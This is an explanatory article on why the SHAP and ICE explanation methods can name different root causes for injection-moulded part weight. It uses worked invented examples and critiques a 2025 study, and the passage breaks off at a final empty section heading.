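# Why SHAP and ICE can name different root causes for the same product-quality outcome

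## What do SHAP and ICE each compute for a single product?

Manufacturers use machine-learning models to predict a product's quality from how a machine made it. Each model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to records of past production. Its inputs, which most papers call features, are numbers such as the temperatures, pressures and times that an operator sets on the machine to make a plastic part. Its output is the prediction, a number such as the part's weight in grams.

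Injection moulding is a typical case. The machine melts plastic, forces it into a mould, holds it under pressure while it starts to set (the packing phase), lets it cool and ejects a part. Suppose one part comes out too heavy and an engineer wants to know why. Root cause analysis is the search for the factor that started such a deviation. A model that predicts weight accurately should help, since it captures how weight depends on the settings, but most accurate models are black boxes. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and a neural network runs the inputs through layers of arithmetic, so an engineer cannot read off from either which setting made this part heavy.

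In *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality*, Muaz, Sajid and colleagues (2025) compared two methods that engineers already use to explain such predictions in injection moulding, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and ICE (individual conditional expectation). They warned that the two methods may suggest different root causes for the same outcome.

SHAP and ICE work with any model, because they only need to run it on altered inputs and compare the predictions. Both give local explanations, which concern the prediction for one product, whereas global explanations describe how a model behaves over a whole set of products. Muaz and colleagues ruled out global methods for this job because average behaviour cannot explain why one production cycle went wrong. SHAP and ICE explain only the model's prediction, so the input behind it may or may not be the cause in the real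 machine.

### Four predictions and an interaction

A small invented example shows both calculations in full. The model has two inputs, melt temperature and packing time, each with two possible values. The table gives the predicted deviation from the target weight in hundredths of a gram.

| | Normal packing time | Long packing time |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal melt temperature** | 0 | +4 |
| **Hot melt** | −2 | +1 |

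A hot melt alone makes the part lighter by 2, and long packing alone makes it heavier by 4. If the two effects added up, a part with both would deviate by +2, but the model predicts +1.

The missing unit is an interaction. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines two inputs as interacting when the change in the prediction from altering one depends on the value of the other. Here a hot melt lowers the prediction by 2 at normal packing time and by 3 at long packing time. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, or 1 − (−2) − 4 = −1. A model with no interactions is additive, meaning that its prediction is a sum of functions with one input each.

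We want to explain the part in the bottom right corner, which was made with a hot melt and long packing and has a predicted deviation of +1.

### Building an ICE curve

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced ICE curves as a way to draw what a black-box model does with one input. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the product's own input values.
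2. Choose one input, and list values for it across its range.
3. Make one copy of the product for each value on the list, changing only the chosen input.
4. Run the model on every copy and plot the predictions against the listed values.

The ICE curve for input $j$ is $f(z, x_{-j})$, where $f$ is the model, $z$ takes each of the listed values, and $x_{-j}$ is the product's own values for every input except $j$.

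For the part with both deviations, the packing-time curve follows the bottom row of the table, where the melt stays hot, from −2 at normal packing to +1 at long packing. The melt curve follows the right-hand column, where packing stays long, from +4 at normal temperature to +1 when hot. Both curves pass through +1 because at the part's own value the copy is identical to the part. With a real machine setting, the list would have more than two values, and the curve could bend or have steps.

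The root-cause application draws one curve per input for a single product. Goldstein and colleagues mention this option in their closing discussion as a way to show how sensitive one prediction is to each input, but they mostly drew the curves of many products for a single input.

Goldstein and colleagues use "conditional" in "individual conditional expectation" to mean that the other inputs stay fixed at the values observed for that product. In probability theory, conditioning on a hot melt would instead mean looking at the values the other settings usually have when the melt is hot. If the operators on a production line always lengthen the cooling time when they run a hotter melt, the ICE curve for melt temperature still keeps the cooling time at that product's observed value.

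When several products share a plot, their curves start at different heights and it gets hard to compare shapes. The centred ICE curve fixes this. It subtracts from each curve its own value at some anchor point $x^*$:

$$f(z, x_{-j}) - f(x^*, x_{-j})$$

Every centred curve is therefore zero at the anchor, and its height elsewhere is the change in the prediction relative to the anchor. Goldstein and colleagues found that the lowest or highest observed value of the input makes the most readable anchor. For an engineer with a faulty part, the normal setting is a more obvious choice. The curve's height at the part's actual value is then the effect on the prediction of leaving the normal setting while everything else about the part stays the same. For long packing on the hot-melt part, that height is 1 − (−2) = +3.

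Centring also makes interactions visible, because an input's centred curves all coincide if it interacts with no other input. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a neural network to about 5,000 Portuguese white wines, predicting tasters' scores from 11 chemical measurements, and drew centred curves for pH. The predicted score rose with pH for the more alcoholic wines, but fell over much of the pH range for many of the less alcoholic ones. The network had therefore fitted an interaction between pH and other inputs, apparently including alcohol.

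Averaging the uncentred curves of many products gives the partial dependence plot, or PDP, an older and global method:

$$PD_j(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(z, x_{i,-j})$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ holds the other input values of product $i$. In an equal mix of normal-melt and hot-melt parts, the partial dependence on packing time goes from −1, the average of 0 and −2, up to +2.5, the average of +4 and +1. Its rise of 3.5 matches neither kind of part. A normal-melt part gains 4 from long packing and a hot-melt part gains 3.

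### Building a SHAP value

SHAP is based on a method for dividing a total fairly. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley studied cooperative games, in which several players earn a joint payoff, and derived a formula for each player's share. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its prediction. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first applied the formula to machine learning in 2010 and 2014, and its use became widespread after Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

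To find out what a player adds, one has to compare the game with and without that player. This is awkward for a model, which generally cannot run with a gap in its list of inputs. The usual solution is to keep a set of other products, the background data, whose values stand in for the inputs that count as absent. A coalition $S$ is a set of inputs that keep the values of the product under study. The value function gives the average prediction when only those inputs are present:

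$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$$

For each background product, SHAP replaces the inputs in $S$ with the values of the product under study, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and runs the model. The average of these predictions is $v(S)$. It equals the average prediction over the background data when $S$ is empty, and the prediction for the product under study when $S$ contains every input. Absent inputs can be filled in other ways, but *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) identifies this method as the one behind widely used algorithms such as KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP.

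When $S$ contains a single input, $v(S)$ is the height of that input's partial dependence plot at the product's value, provided the plot averages over the same background data. Friedman and Popescu define partial dependence for larger sets of inputs with the same expression. So although SHAP explains one product, it is computed entirely from averages over a set of products, unless the background contains only one product.

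Next comes the contribution of an input. When input $j$ joins a coalition $S$, the value changes by $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$. With interactions, this difference depends on which inputs joined earlier, so there is no single number to report. Shapley's answer is to let the inputs join one at a time in every possible order, record what $j$ adds in each order, and take the mean. Collecting the orders in which the same inputs precede $j$ gives the usual formula for the SHAP value:

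$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. Six machine settings can join in 720 orders, but these pass through only 64 distinct coalitions. The number of coalitions doubles with each further input, so software often samples orders. Muaz and colleagues used a sampled version. An ICE curve takes much less computation, because it needs only one run of the model per listed value.

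Whatever the order, the contributions take the value from the average prediction up to the prediction for the product, so they always add up to the same gap. The averages inherit this:

$$\phi_1 + \dots + \phi_d = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

The SHAP values for one observation sum to its prediction minus the mean prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Lecture slides from the course Interpretable Machine Learning give an example in which a random forest predicts bicycle rentals from humidity, temperature and wind speed. The prediction for one observation is 2,573 and the mean prediction is 4,515. The three SHAP values must therefore sum to −1,942, however the model combines the weather inputs.

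Many rules could divide −1,942 into three parts. Lundberg and Lee used older results from game theory to show that the Shapley formula is the only additive one that satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions. The first is that an absent input gets a share of zero. The second is that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its share must not go down. People often give this theorem as their reason for trusting SHAP over other methods. But the theorem takes the treatment of absent inputs as given, and it concerns how to divide a gap between predictions, so it would hold even for a model that had learned something false about the machine.

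### The same part under both methods

If the only background product is the normal part, with a deviation of 0, each value of $v$ is a cell of the table, and there are two orders to work through.

| Order of joining | Hot melt adds | Long packing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hot melt first | −2 − 0 = −2 | 1 − (−2) = +3 |
| Long packing first | 1 − 4 = −3 | 4 − 0 = +4 |
| **SHAP value (mean)** | **−2.5** | **+3.5** |

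The SHAP values sum to +1, which is the gap between this part and the normal one.

ICE starts from the finished part and moves one setting back to normal along its curve. Returning to a normal melt temperature moves the prediction from +1 to +4, so the effect of the hot melt is 1 − 4 = −3. Returning to normal packing moves it from +1 to −2, so the effect of long packing is 1 − (−2) = +3.

When an engineer ranks the settings by the size of their effect, SHAP puts packing time first and ICE gives a tie. Both calculations are correct and use the same four predictions. ICE measures the effect of changing each setting only after the other has already changed, while SHAP averages that effect with the effect of changing the setting first. The ICE effects also sum to 0 rather than +1, because ICE does not require them to account for the whole deviation.

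The signs also matter when repairing the process. The part is too heavy, and under both methods only long packing pushes the weight up. But resetting packing alone would overshoot to −2, which is further from the target than the original +1. Resetting the melt alone would make the part even heavier, and only resetting both would bring the weight back to 0.

SHAP values also depend on the choice of background data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes two common starting points, the prediction for one reference input and the average prediction over many. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) connects the two by proving that SHAP values for a background set equal the average of the SHAP values computed against each background product separately.

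A different background can change which cause SHAP ranks first. If half the background were normal parts and half were parts with long packing only, the average prediction would be +2. Compared with a part that already has long packing, this product has the same packing time, so packing gets 0 and the hot melt gets the whole gap of 1 − 4 = −3. Averaging these values with the earlier ones gives −2.75 for the hot melt and +1.75 for long packing, so the hot melt now ranks first. The two values sum to −1, which is the product's prediction of 1 minus the average of 2. The ICE effects stay the same because an ICE curve for one product uses no background data.

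Changing an input can move a model's prediction in the opposite direction from what the SHAP values suggest. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give an example in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. They took a model that predicts heart disease and plotted the SHAP values for age of one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rose with age, so a doctor would naturally conclude that the same patient would have a higher predicted risk if older. But when the researchers varied that patient's age and held everything else fixed, which gives an ICE curve, the predicted risk fell.

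The change in an input's SHAP value can differ from the change along its ICE curve because changing one input can also change the SHAP values of all the others. The moulding example contains a mild case of this. With the normal part as background, the part that has only a hot melt has a SHAP value of 0 for packing time and −2 for the hot melt. Lengthening the packing raises the SHAP value of packing time by 3.5 but raises the prediction by only 3, because the hot melt's SHAP value drops from −2 to −2.5. In an additive model, the other SHAP values would stay the same, and the change in an input's SHAP value would equal the change along its ICE curve.

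## What happened when both were tried on an injection-moulding machine?

Muaz and colleagues tested SHAP and ICE on polypropylene parts. They had changed the machine's settings on purpose, so for some parts they knew in advance which setting was responsible. They weighed each part after the machine ejected it. Their models used six settings that affect weight as inputs: injection speed, cooling time, packing pressure, packing time, mould temperature and melt temperature.

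The machine also recorded pressures and temperatures during each cycle. Muaz and colleagues left these out for simplicity and so that any cause a method named would be something an operator could adjust. As a result, neither method could name a cause outside the six settings, such as a bad batch of plastic.

### Six settings in 77 combinations

The team picked the combinations with a central composite design, a standard plan for experiments with several adjustable factors. Each setting took five values.

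| Setting | Lowest | Low | Middle | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection speed (cm³/s) | 11.71 | 15.43 | 17.46 | 19.49 | 23.21 |
| Cooling time (s) | 3.79 | 5.08 | 5.79 | 6.49 | 7.79 |
| Packing pressure (bar) | 250 | 346.97 | 400 | 453.03 | 550 |
| Packing time (s) | 1.03 | 1.67 | 2.03 | 2.38 | 3.03 |
| Mould temperature (°C) | 30 | 39.7 | 45 | 50.3 | 60 |
| Melt temperature (°C) | 220 | 232.93 | 240 | 247.07 | 260 |

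A central composite design has three kinds of combination:

- 64 cube points, which cover every way of putting all six settings at either low or high.
- 12 star points, which move one setting to its lowest or highest value and leave the other five in the middle.
- One centre point, with everything in the middle.

The machine made 20 parts with each of the 77 combinations, or 1,540 in total.

Muaz and colleagues call this plan face-centred, but NIST's *Comparisons of response surface designs*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, defines a face-centred design as having only three values per setting. The five values fit a rotatable design, in which the star points lie further out than the cube points. NIST's *What are small composite designs?* gives the ratio of the two distances as the fourth root of the number of cube points. For 64 cube points that is 2.83, which matches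 the table, where the extreme packing pressures are 150 bar from the middle and the low and high ones are 53.03 bar from it. So if the table is right, the parts with one changed setting had that setting moved almost three times as far from the middle as any setting in the cube points.

The six settings are uncorrelated because the design pairs high values of each setting equally often with high and low values of every other. This rules out a common problem in ordinary production, where operators tend to change settings together. The settings are still not independent, because whenever one is at an extreme, the other five are exactly in the middle. This matters for the interaction evidence.

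To save time, the team ran combinations with the same mould and melt temperatures together, so a slow drift in the machine during the experiment could look like an effect of temperature.

### How accurate were the models?

Muaz and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms and chose two very different ones to explain, a random forest and a small neural network with two hidden layers of eight and four neurons. If the SHAP and ICE rankings showed the same pattern on both models, it would be less likely to come from a quirk of one of them.

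The random forest's predictions were off by 0.0037 g on average and the neural network's by 0.0051 g. These errors are 0.031% and 0.043% of the part's weight, which implies a part of just under 12 g. The percentages are small partly because they are relative to the whole weight, and the experiment changed only a small fraction of it. Muaz and colleagues therefore also divided the errors by the range of weights in the data, about 0.49 g. This gives errors of 0.79% and 1.03%, which are still small enough to tell most of the changes in weight apart.

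The neural network was less dependable than its error suggests. Of ten training runs with different random starting values, eight ended with errors between 0.0051 and 0.0078 g, but two got stuck at about 0.086 g. Applying SHAP or ICE to either of those two networks would have meant explaining a bad model.

The test errors show that the models reproduce the 77 combinations of settings well, but they don't show how well the models predict any other combination. The team trained the models on 60% of the parts, used 10% for validation and kept 30% for testing, stratifying the split so that the test set included six parts from every combination. The models had therefore already seen parts with exactly the same settings as each test part. Both ICE and SHAP depend on predictions for other combinations whenever they alter a part's settings.

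### Do the settings interact?

Muaz and colleagues wanted to show that the settings interact, because they believed interactions were the reason the two methods disagree. They used Friedman's H-statistic, which comes from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It measures how much of a joint effect is left over after adding up the separate effects. For two inputs $j$ and $k$ it is

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[PD_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - PD_j(x_{ij}) - PD_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i PD_{jk}^2(x_{ij}, x_{ik})}$$

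Here $PD_j$ and $PD_k$ are the partial dependence functions of the single inputs, and $PD_{jk}$ is the joint one. Each is shifted so that its average over the data is zero. The sums run over the products. If the inputs don't interact, the joint function is the sum of the single ones and $H_{jk}$ is 0. If they affect the prediction only through their interaction, $H_{jk}$ is 1.

In the invented example with hot melt and long packing, if the four cells of the table hold equal numbers of parts, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by 0.25 in every cell, with alternating signs. The squares of these differences sum to 0.25, against 18.75 for the joint effect, so $H^2$ is about 0.013 and $H$ is about 0.12. An interaction that accounts for little more than 1% of the joint effect's variance was enough to produce a clear first place under SHAP but a tie under ICE.

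A second version of the statistic measures whether an input interacts with anything at all:

$$H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[f(x_i) - PD_j(x_{ij}) - PD_{-j}(x_{i,-j})\right]^2}{\sum_i f^2(x_i)}$$

where $PD_{-j}$ is the partial dependence on all inputs except $j$, and $f$ is also centred on zero. Muaz and colleagues computed this version for the random forest on 100 randomly chosen test parts. Melt temperature and packing time had the largest values.

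A positive $H$ is weak evidence of an interaction by itself. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* warns that random variation in the data can produce interactions in a model when the real process has none. It recommends generating artificial data without interactions, refitting the model to them many times and seeing how large $H$ gets by chance. Muaz and colleagues acknowledged that their interactions might not be significant. They instead checked them by varying one setting in the random forest at several melt temperatures, with the remaining settings held at their averages, and comparing the changes in predicted weight.

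| Change in setting | Melt temperature | Change in predicted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Packing pressure, 346.97 to 453.03 bar | 220 °C | 0.12 g |
| Packing pressure, 346.97 to 453.03 bar | about 247 °C | 0.05 g |
| Packing time, 1.03 to 3.03 s | 240 °C | 0.49 g |
| Packing time, 1.03 to 3.03 s | about 247 °C | 0.25 g |

In both comparisons the predicted effect roughly halves in the hotter melt, which looks like a strong interaction, but the machine made parts at the settings for only one of the four rows. That is the 0.49 g row, where packing times of 1.03 and 3.03 s at 240 °C are star points. If the table of settings is right, nobody ran those two packing times at 247 °C, and nobody varied the packing pressure at 220 °C. The 0.05 g row uses pressures and a melt temperature that were run together, but never with the other four settings at their middle values.

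A random forest can easily produce a false interaction from gaps like these. Each of its trees sorts parts into groups by their settings and predicts the average weight of the training parts in each group. Suppose a tree first separates the parts with a melt hotter than about 243 °C. Within that group, packing time only took the values 1.67, 2.03 and 2.38 s. The tree therefore predicts the same weight at 1.03 s as at 1.67 s, and the same at 3.03 s as at 2.38 s, so its predicted effect of packing time is smaller than at 240 °C. This would happen even if packing time had the same effect in the real machine at every melt temperature. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* notes that associations between inputs other than strong correlation can also induce spurious interactions.

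The comparison of seven algorithms gives another reason for doubt. One of them, ridge regression, in its usual form predicts weight as a weighted sum of the settings, so it cannot include interactions. Its average error was 0.0056 g, barely worse than the neural network's 0.0051 g. Unless the team added terms for combinations of settings, it's hard to see how ridge regression could do so well if interactions of 0.07 or 0.24 g, the differences in the table above, were common among the real parts. The settings may well interact, and the random forest was somewhat more accurate than ridge regression, but the interactions in the measured weights are probably much smaller than these figures suggest.

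### How each method became a ranking

An engineer who wants a single root cause needs one score per setting. For SHAP, Muaz and colleagues took the absolute value of each setting's SHAP value. For ICE they needed to turn a whole curve into a number, and used its standard deviation, the ICE spread:

$$s_j = \mathrm{SD}_z\left[f(z, x_{-j})\right]$$

where $z$ runs over the values of setting $j$. They then scaled the scores from 0 for the lowest impact to 1 for the highest. Using the difference between the top and bottom of each ICE curve instead of the standard deviation gave them the same results.

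The ICE spread is based on the idea that an input with a flat curve is unimportant. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, had already scored inputs by the standard deviation of their partial dependence plots. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, took the standard deviation of each ICE curve and averaged it over many curves, so that opposite effects in different designs would not cancel. They applied it to problems such as wind-turbine fatigue and airfoil aerodynamics. Both groups used their scores to find which inputs matter most across the whole range of possible designs, whereas Muaz and colleagues used the same kind of score to explain why one particular part deviated.

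Neither score keeps the direction of the effect, which mattered for repairing the part in the invented example. An engineer would need to go back to the signed SHAP values or the ICE curves to find out whether to raise or lower the setting.

### Packing time or the setting that changed?

Muaz and colleagues used both methods to rank the settings for the test parts and repeated this ten times with different random splits of the data. They assumed that a part has its ideal weight when all six settings are in the middle.

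ICE ranked packing time first for every test part, in both the random forest and the neural network, even when the team had changed only the mould temperature or only the injection speed.

SHAP ranked the changed setting first in every case except cooling time in the random forest. Muaz and colleagues call the differences between the random forest and the neural network trivial, and suggest they may come from the relationships each model found, the scaling of the neural network's inputs or the remaining prediction errors. But an engineer using SHAP with the random forest to diagnose a part spoiled by the wrong cooling time would have checked the wrong setting first.

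| Setting changed alone | First under ICE | First under SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Packing time | Packing time | Packing time |
| Cooling time | Packing time | Cooling time in the neural network, another setting in the random forest |
| Any of the other four | Packing time | The changed setting |

According to the study, SHAP and ICE gave different root causes because SHAP includes the contributions of the other settings and ICE does not. However, a score based on the whole ICE curve could favour packing time even if the settings did not interact. Packing time had the largest effect of any setting. Moving it from its lowest to its highest value changed the random forest's predicted weight by 0.49 g, about as much as the whole range of weights in the experiment.

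The two methods may also have disagreed less often than the result suggests. Muaz and colleagues write that SHAP named packing time first when packing time had been altered. Packing time was altered in all 64 cube points. If the statement holds for the cube points as well, SHAP and ICE agreed on the large majority of test parts, and the clear disagreements came from the ten star points that changed one of the other five settings.

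### The test for a correct cause

Muaz and colleagues judged SHAP to be right and ICE to be wrong, reasoning that when only one of the six settings moves from its middle value, that setting must be the cause of any deviation in weight. This is a sensible standard for a controlled experiment, even if one might object to calling the moved setting a root cause on an ordinary production line.

However, the rankings can only be checked against a known cause for the star points, which account for 12 of the 77 combinations and 72 of the roughly 460 test parts. In the 64 cube points, all six settings were away from the middle at once, so there is no single true cause. The experiment therefore can't be used to judge how good the rankings are for those parts. Repeating the analysis with ten random splits makes the scores more stable, but it doesn't add any cases with a known cause.

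The star points are also the easiest cases. An engineer who knows the target settings could find the cause without a model, by looking for the one setting that is off target. Passing this test is a reasonable minimum for a root cause analysis method, and ICE spread fails it for five of the six settings. But the test doesn't cover parts made with several settings off target at once, which are the ones people need help with.

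Muaz and colleagues acknowledge that following ICE by adjusting packing time is a workable way to correct the weight, but they worry about the part's other qualities. If the melt was too hot and the operator changes the packing time to compensate, the weight may return to its target while the melt stays too hot, and some other quality may suffer. This concern is plausible, but they didn't test it by correcting real parts in both ways and measuring the side effects. They leave the analysis of several qualities at once to future work.

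Muaz and colleagues repeated the comparison for a second quality, the flatness of one area of the part, using only the random forest. ICE again put packing time first throughout, while the SHAP scores rose for whichever setting had changed. They present this as a validation in another setup. It shows that the pattern isn't limited to weight, but the product and the plan of settings were the same, so it gives little evidence about other machines or materials.

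Muaz and colleagues expect the result to carry over to injection moulding in general because settings interact there too. They published the study in the *Journal of Manufacturing Processes* (volume 145) in July 2025, after posting a preprint in April. No replication on another machine seems to have appeared since.

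## Can the two disagree when no inputs interact?

The two scores that Muaz and colleagues compared can name different causes even in an additive model, where no input's effect depends on another input, although their paper attributes the different rankings to interactions. A SHAP value measures how far an input's current value has moved the prediction for one product. The ICE spread measures how much the prediction would vary if that input moved through its whole range. An input with a strong effect can therefore have a large ICE spread but a SHAP value of zero if it is at its usual value in that product.

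### Both scores in an additive model

An additive model has the form

$$f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$$

where $c$ is a constant and each $g_j$ is a function of one input. The ICE curve for input $j$ is $g_j(z)$ plus the constant and the terms for all the other inputs. Those terms set the height of the curve but don't change its shape, so the ICE spread is

$$s_j = \mathrm{SD}_z\left[g_j(z)\right]$$

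The product's own values have dropped out. Every product gets the same ICE spreads and the same ranking, whatever went wrong with it.

The SHAP value does depend on the product. When input $j$ joins a coalition, $g_j(x_j)$ replaces the average of $g_j$ over the background data, and nothing else changes. The contribution is the same in every order of joining, which gives

$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - E\left[g_j(X_j)\right]$$

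Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that SHAP recovers the terms of an additive model even when the inputs are correlated, as long as it fills in absent inputs without regard to the inputs it keeps. They also point out that SHAP values are unrelated to the model's slope around the product, so changing an input can change the prediction even if its SHAP value is zero.

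The two scores are still related. If the values of $z$ occur as often as they do in the background data, the ICE spread $s_j$ is the root mean square of input $j$'s SHAP values over all the background products. It then gives the typical size of the SHAP value, which may be very different from its size for the one product an engineer wants to explain.

### A part with one wrong setting

In an invented example, a model predicts weight from three settings, each at level −1, 0 or +1, where 0 is the target. The background data contain every combination of levels equally often. Each setting has a linear effect on weight, and the effects add up. One part was made with the melt too hot, at level +1, and the other two settings on target.

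| | Packing time | Melt temperature | Packing pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect of one level up** | +0.25 g | −0.10 g | +0.06 g |
| **Level in this part** | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| **ICE spread** | 0.204 g | 0.082 g | 0.049 g |
| **SHAP value** | 0 | −0.10 g | 0 |

The ICE spread of each setting is the size of its effect times 0.816, the standard deviation of −1, 0 and 1. Packing time ranks first by this measure because it has the steepest line. SHAP attributes the whole deviation of −0.10 g to melt temperature, the only setting off target.

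SHAP and ICE can disagree even in this model, which has no interactions. ICE spread ranks packing time first in all 27 possible combinations of levels. SHAP ranks it first only in the 18 where packing time is off target. In eight of the other nine, SHAP ranks melt temperature or packing pressure first, and in the last one every setting is on target, so there is nothing to explain. Muaz and colleagues reported much the same pattern for their real parts.

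The ICE spread also depends on the range the curve covers. If the levels of packing pressure were −5, 0 and +5, its spread would be 0.245 g, larger than that of packing time. The part with the hot melt would then get a different "root cause", although neither the part nor the effect of pressure on weight had changed.

### Reading the moulding curves differently

In the moulding experiment, the cause was known only for parts made with exactly one setting off its middle value. For these parts, an engineer could skip the standard deviation, centre each setting's ICE curve on the middle value and read the curve at the part's actual value for that setting.

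Let $m$ be the combination with all six settings in the middle, and let $x$ be a part that differs from it only in setting $j$. The result for the changed setting is

$$f(x) - f(m_j, x_{-j}) = f(x) - f(m)$$

and for any other setting $k$, which is already at its middle value, it is

$$f(x) - f(m_k, x_{-k}) = f(x) - f(x) = 0$$

The changed setting gets the whole predicted deviation and the other five get exactly zero. This holds for any model that predicts a deviation, however strongly its inputs interact. It also holds for the parts with a changed cooling time, where SHAP ranked another setting first in the random forest.

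The ICE curves contained the right answer, but Muaz and colleagues discarded it when they reduced each curve to its standard deviation. They also tried the difference between the top and bottom of the curve, which has the same flaw because neither summary depends on where the part lies along the curve. This conclusion follows from the formulas, not from rerunning the study's data, but it explains the reported failure of ICE more directly than interactions do.

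If only setting $j$ is off target and the target product $m$ is the only background product, SHAP gives the same result as the ICE curves centred at $m$, whatever the model. Every coalition that contains $j$ has the value $f(x)$ and every other coalition has the value $f(m)$, so $j$ gets the full difference. Interactions can make the methods disagree only if at least two settings are off target or SHAP measures from a different baseline.

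The ICE rankings in the study don't seem to result from interactions either. Packing time came first for every test part. An additive model would also rank the same setting first for every part, whereas strong interactions could have changed the order from part to part. An easy test would be to compute both scores for the ridge regression that Muaz and colleagues trained. If that model has no interactions, ICE spread would rank the settings identically for every part, while SHAP should nearly always rank the setting that had changed first.

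### What the ICE spread is good for

Some engineers do want to know which setting has the most influence on weight in general, for instance to decide which one to control most tightly. This is the subject of sensitivity analysis, and one of its standard measures is the total Sobol' index. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) gives it as

$$T_j = \frac{E_{X_{-j}}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-j})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

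where $Y$ is the prediction. To get the numerator, one holds every input except $j$ at the values of one product, takes the variance of the prediction as $j$ varies, and averages the result over many products. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes the index as the average variability in the output due to changes in that one input.

If the inputs are independent and $z$ follows the distribution of input $j$, the variance for each product is the square of its ICE spread. Therefore

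$$E\left[s_j^2\right] = T_j \, \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

and the average squared ICE spread is the total Sobol' index before the division by the total variance. In the invented example, the index is 82% for packing time, 13% for melt temperature and 5% for packing pressure. Those figures describe the process well, but they're no help in explaining a part whose packing time was right.

The version in the moulding study gives a slightly different sensitivity. Its formula weights all five values of a setting equally, so the two extremes account for two fifths of the weight. In the experiment, each setting was at an extreme in only 2 of the 77 combinations. The ICE spreads therefore give the extremes far more weight than the experiment did.

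*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) states that explanations are consistent when a model has no interactions and its inputs are independent. It counts two explanations as disagreeing only if both describe the same kind of model behaviour, so the invented example does not contradict it. This condition comes from *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes local explanations of one prediction from sensitivity explanations of the variance of predictions. *GRANITE* treats the ICE curve itself as a local explanation, but the moulding study took the curve's standard deviation, which turns it into a measure of variance, and compared that with a local SHAP value.

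In an additive model, the ICE spread of a single part equals the standard deviation of the partial dependence plot, which is the global importance score that Greenwell and colleagues proposed. This is hard to reconcile with the decision of Muaz and colleagues to rule out global methods. Greenwell and colleagues tried their score, which does not depend on which observation is being explained, on data simulated from $Y = 1 + 3X_1 - 5X_2$ plus a little noise, with both inputs ranging evenly from 0 to 1. The second input came out about 1.65 times as important as the first, close to the ratio of the slopes' magnitudes, 1.67.

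### Averaging the spread over many designs

Palar and colleagues use the ICE spread for sensitivity analysis, averaging it over many curves to get one score per input. *Variable Importance Plots*, which introduces the vip software package, already describes an averaged ICE score and notes that it matches the partial dependence score when the curves are parallel. Palar and colleagues add a second score, the standard deviation of the spread across curves, to show how much an input's influence depends on the other inputs.

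They also prove that the averaged ICE spread is never smaller than the spread of the partial dependence plot for a large class of functions:

$$E_{x_{-j}}\left[s_j\right] \ge \mathrm{SD}_z\left[PD_j(z)\right]$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal in an additive model. The proof covers any function that is a finite sum of products, each multiplying a function of input $j$ by a function of the other inputs. This includes all polynomials. Palar and colleagues conjecture that the inequality holds more generally. It does hold for any finite set of ICE curves, because the partial dependence plot is the average of the curves and the standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations.

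Averaging the spreads differs slightly from computing the total Sobol' index, which averages their squares. Palar and colleagues show the difference with a function from Goldstein and colleagues, in which each input ranges from −1 to 1. The output is $0.2x_1 - 5x_2$, plus $10x_2$ whenever $x_3$ is positive. The total Sobol' indices of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are nearly equal, at 0.997 and 0.998, but their averaged ICE spreads are 2.91 and 2.51.

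Every curve for $x_2$ is a line with a slope of 5 or −5, so all of them have the same spread, about 2.9. The curves for $x_3$ have a step whose height depends on $x_2$, so their spreads run from 0 to 5. These spreads average 2.5, but their root mean square is also about 2.9. The slope for $x_2$ reverses with the sign of $x_3$ while the spread stays the same, so identical spreads don't prove that a model is additive.

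The main comparison covered the Friedman function (a standard test formula with five inputs), the bending load on a wind turbine's tower, and the drag of airfoils. For the turbine and the airfoils, the team first fitted polynomial models, which explained 97% and 99.4% of the variance in held-out data. They compared the averaged ICE spread with Sobol' indices, the partial dependence score and the average size of the SHAP values.

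| Problem | Where the rankings agreed | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman function, 5 inputs | Whole order, apart from a near tie between two inputs | No clear difference |
| Wind turbine, 5 inputs | Wind speed first, wave period and platform direction negligible | The ICE score put wind direction slightly above wave height, and SHAP gave it about half the importance of wave height |
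| Airfoil drag, 9 inputs | The four most important inputs, led by the angle of attack | Order of the less important inputs |

ICE and SHAP mostly agreed here because Palar and colleagues averaged both over many designs. The average size of the SHAP values measures typical influence, much like the ICE spread. The moulding study averaged neither score over parts, so we can infer little from this agreement about whether ICE spread can diagnose a single part.

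### Where SHAP measures from

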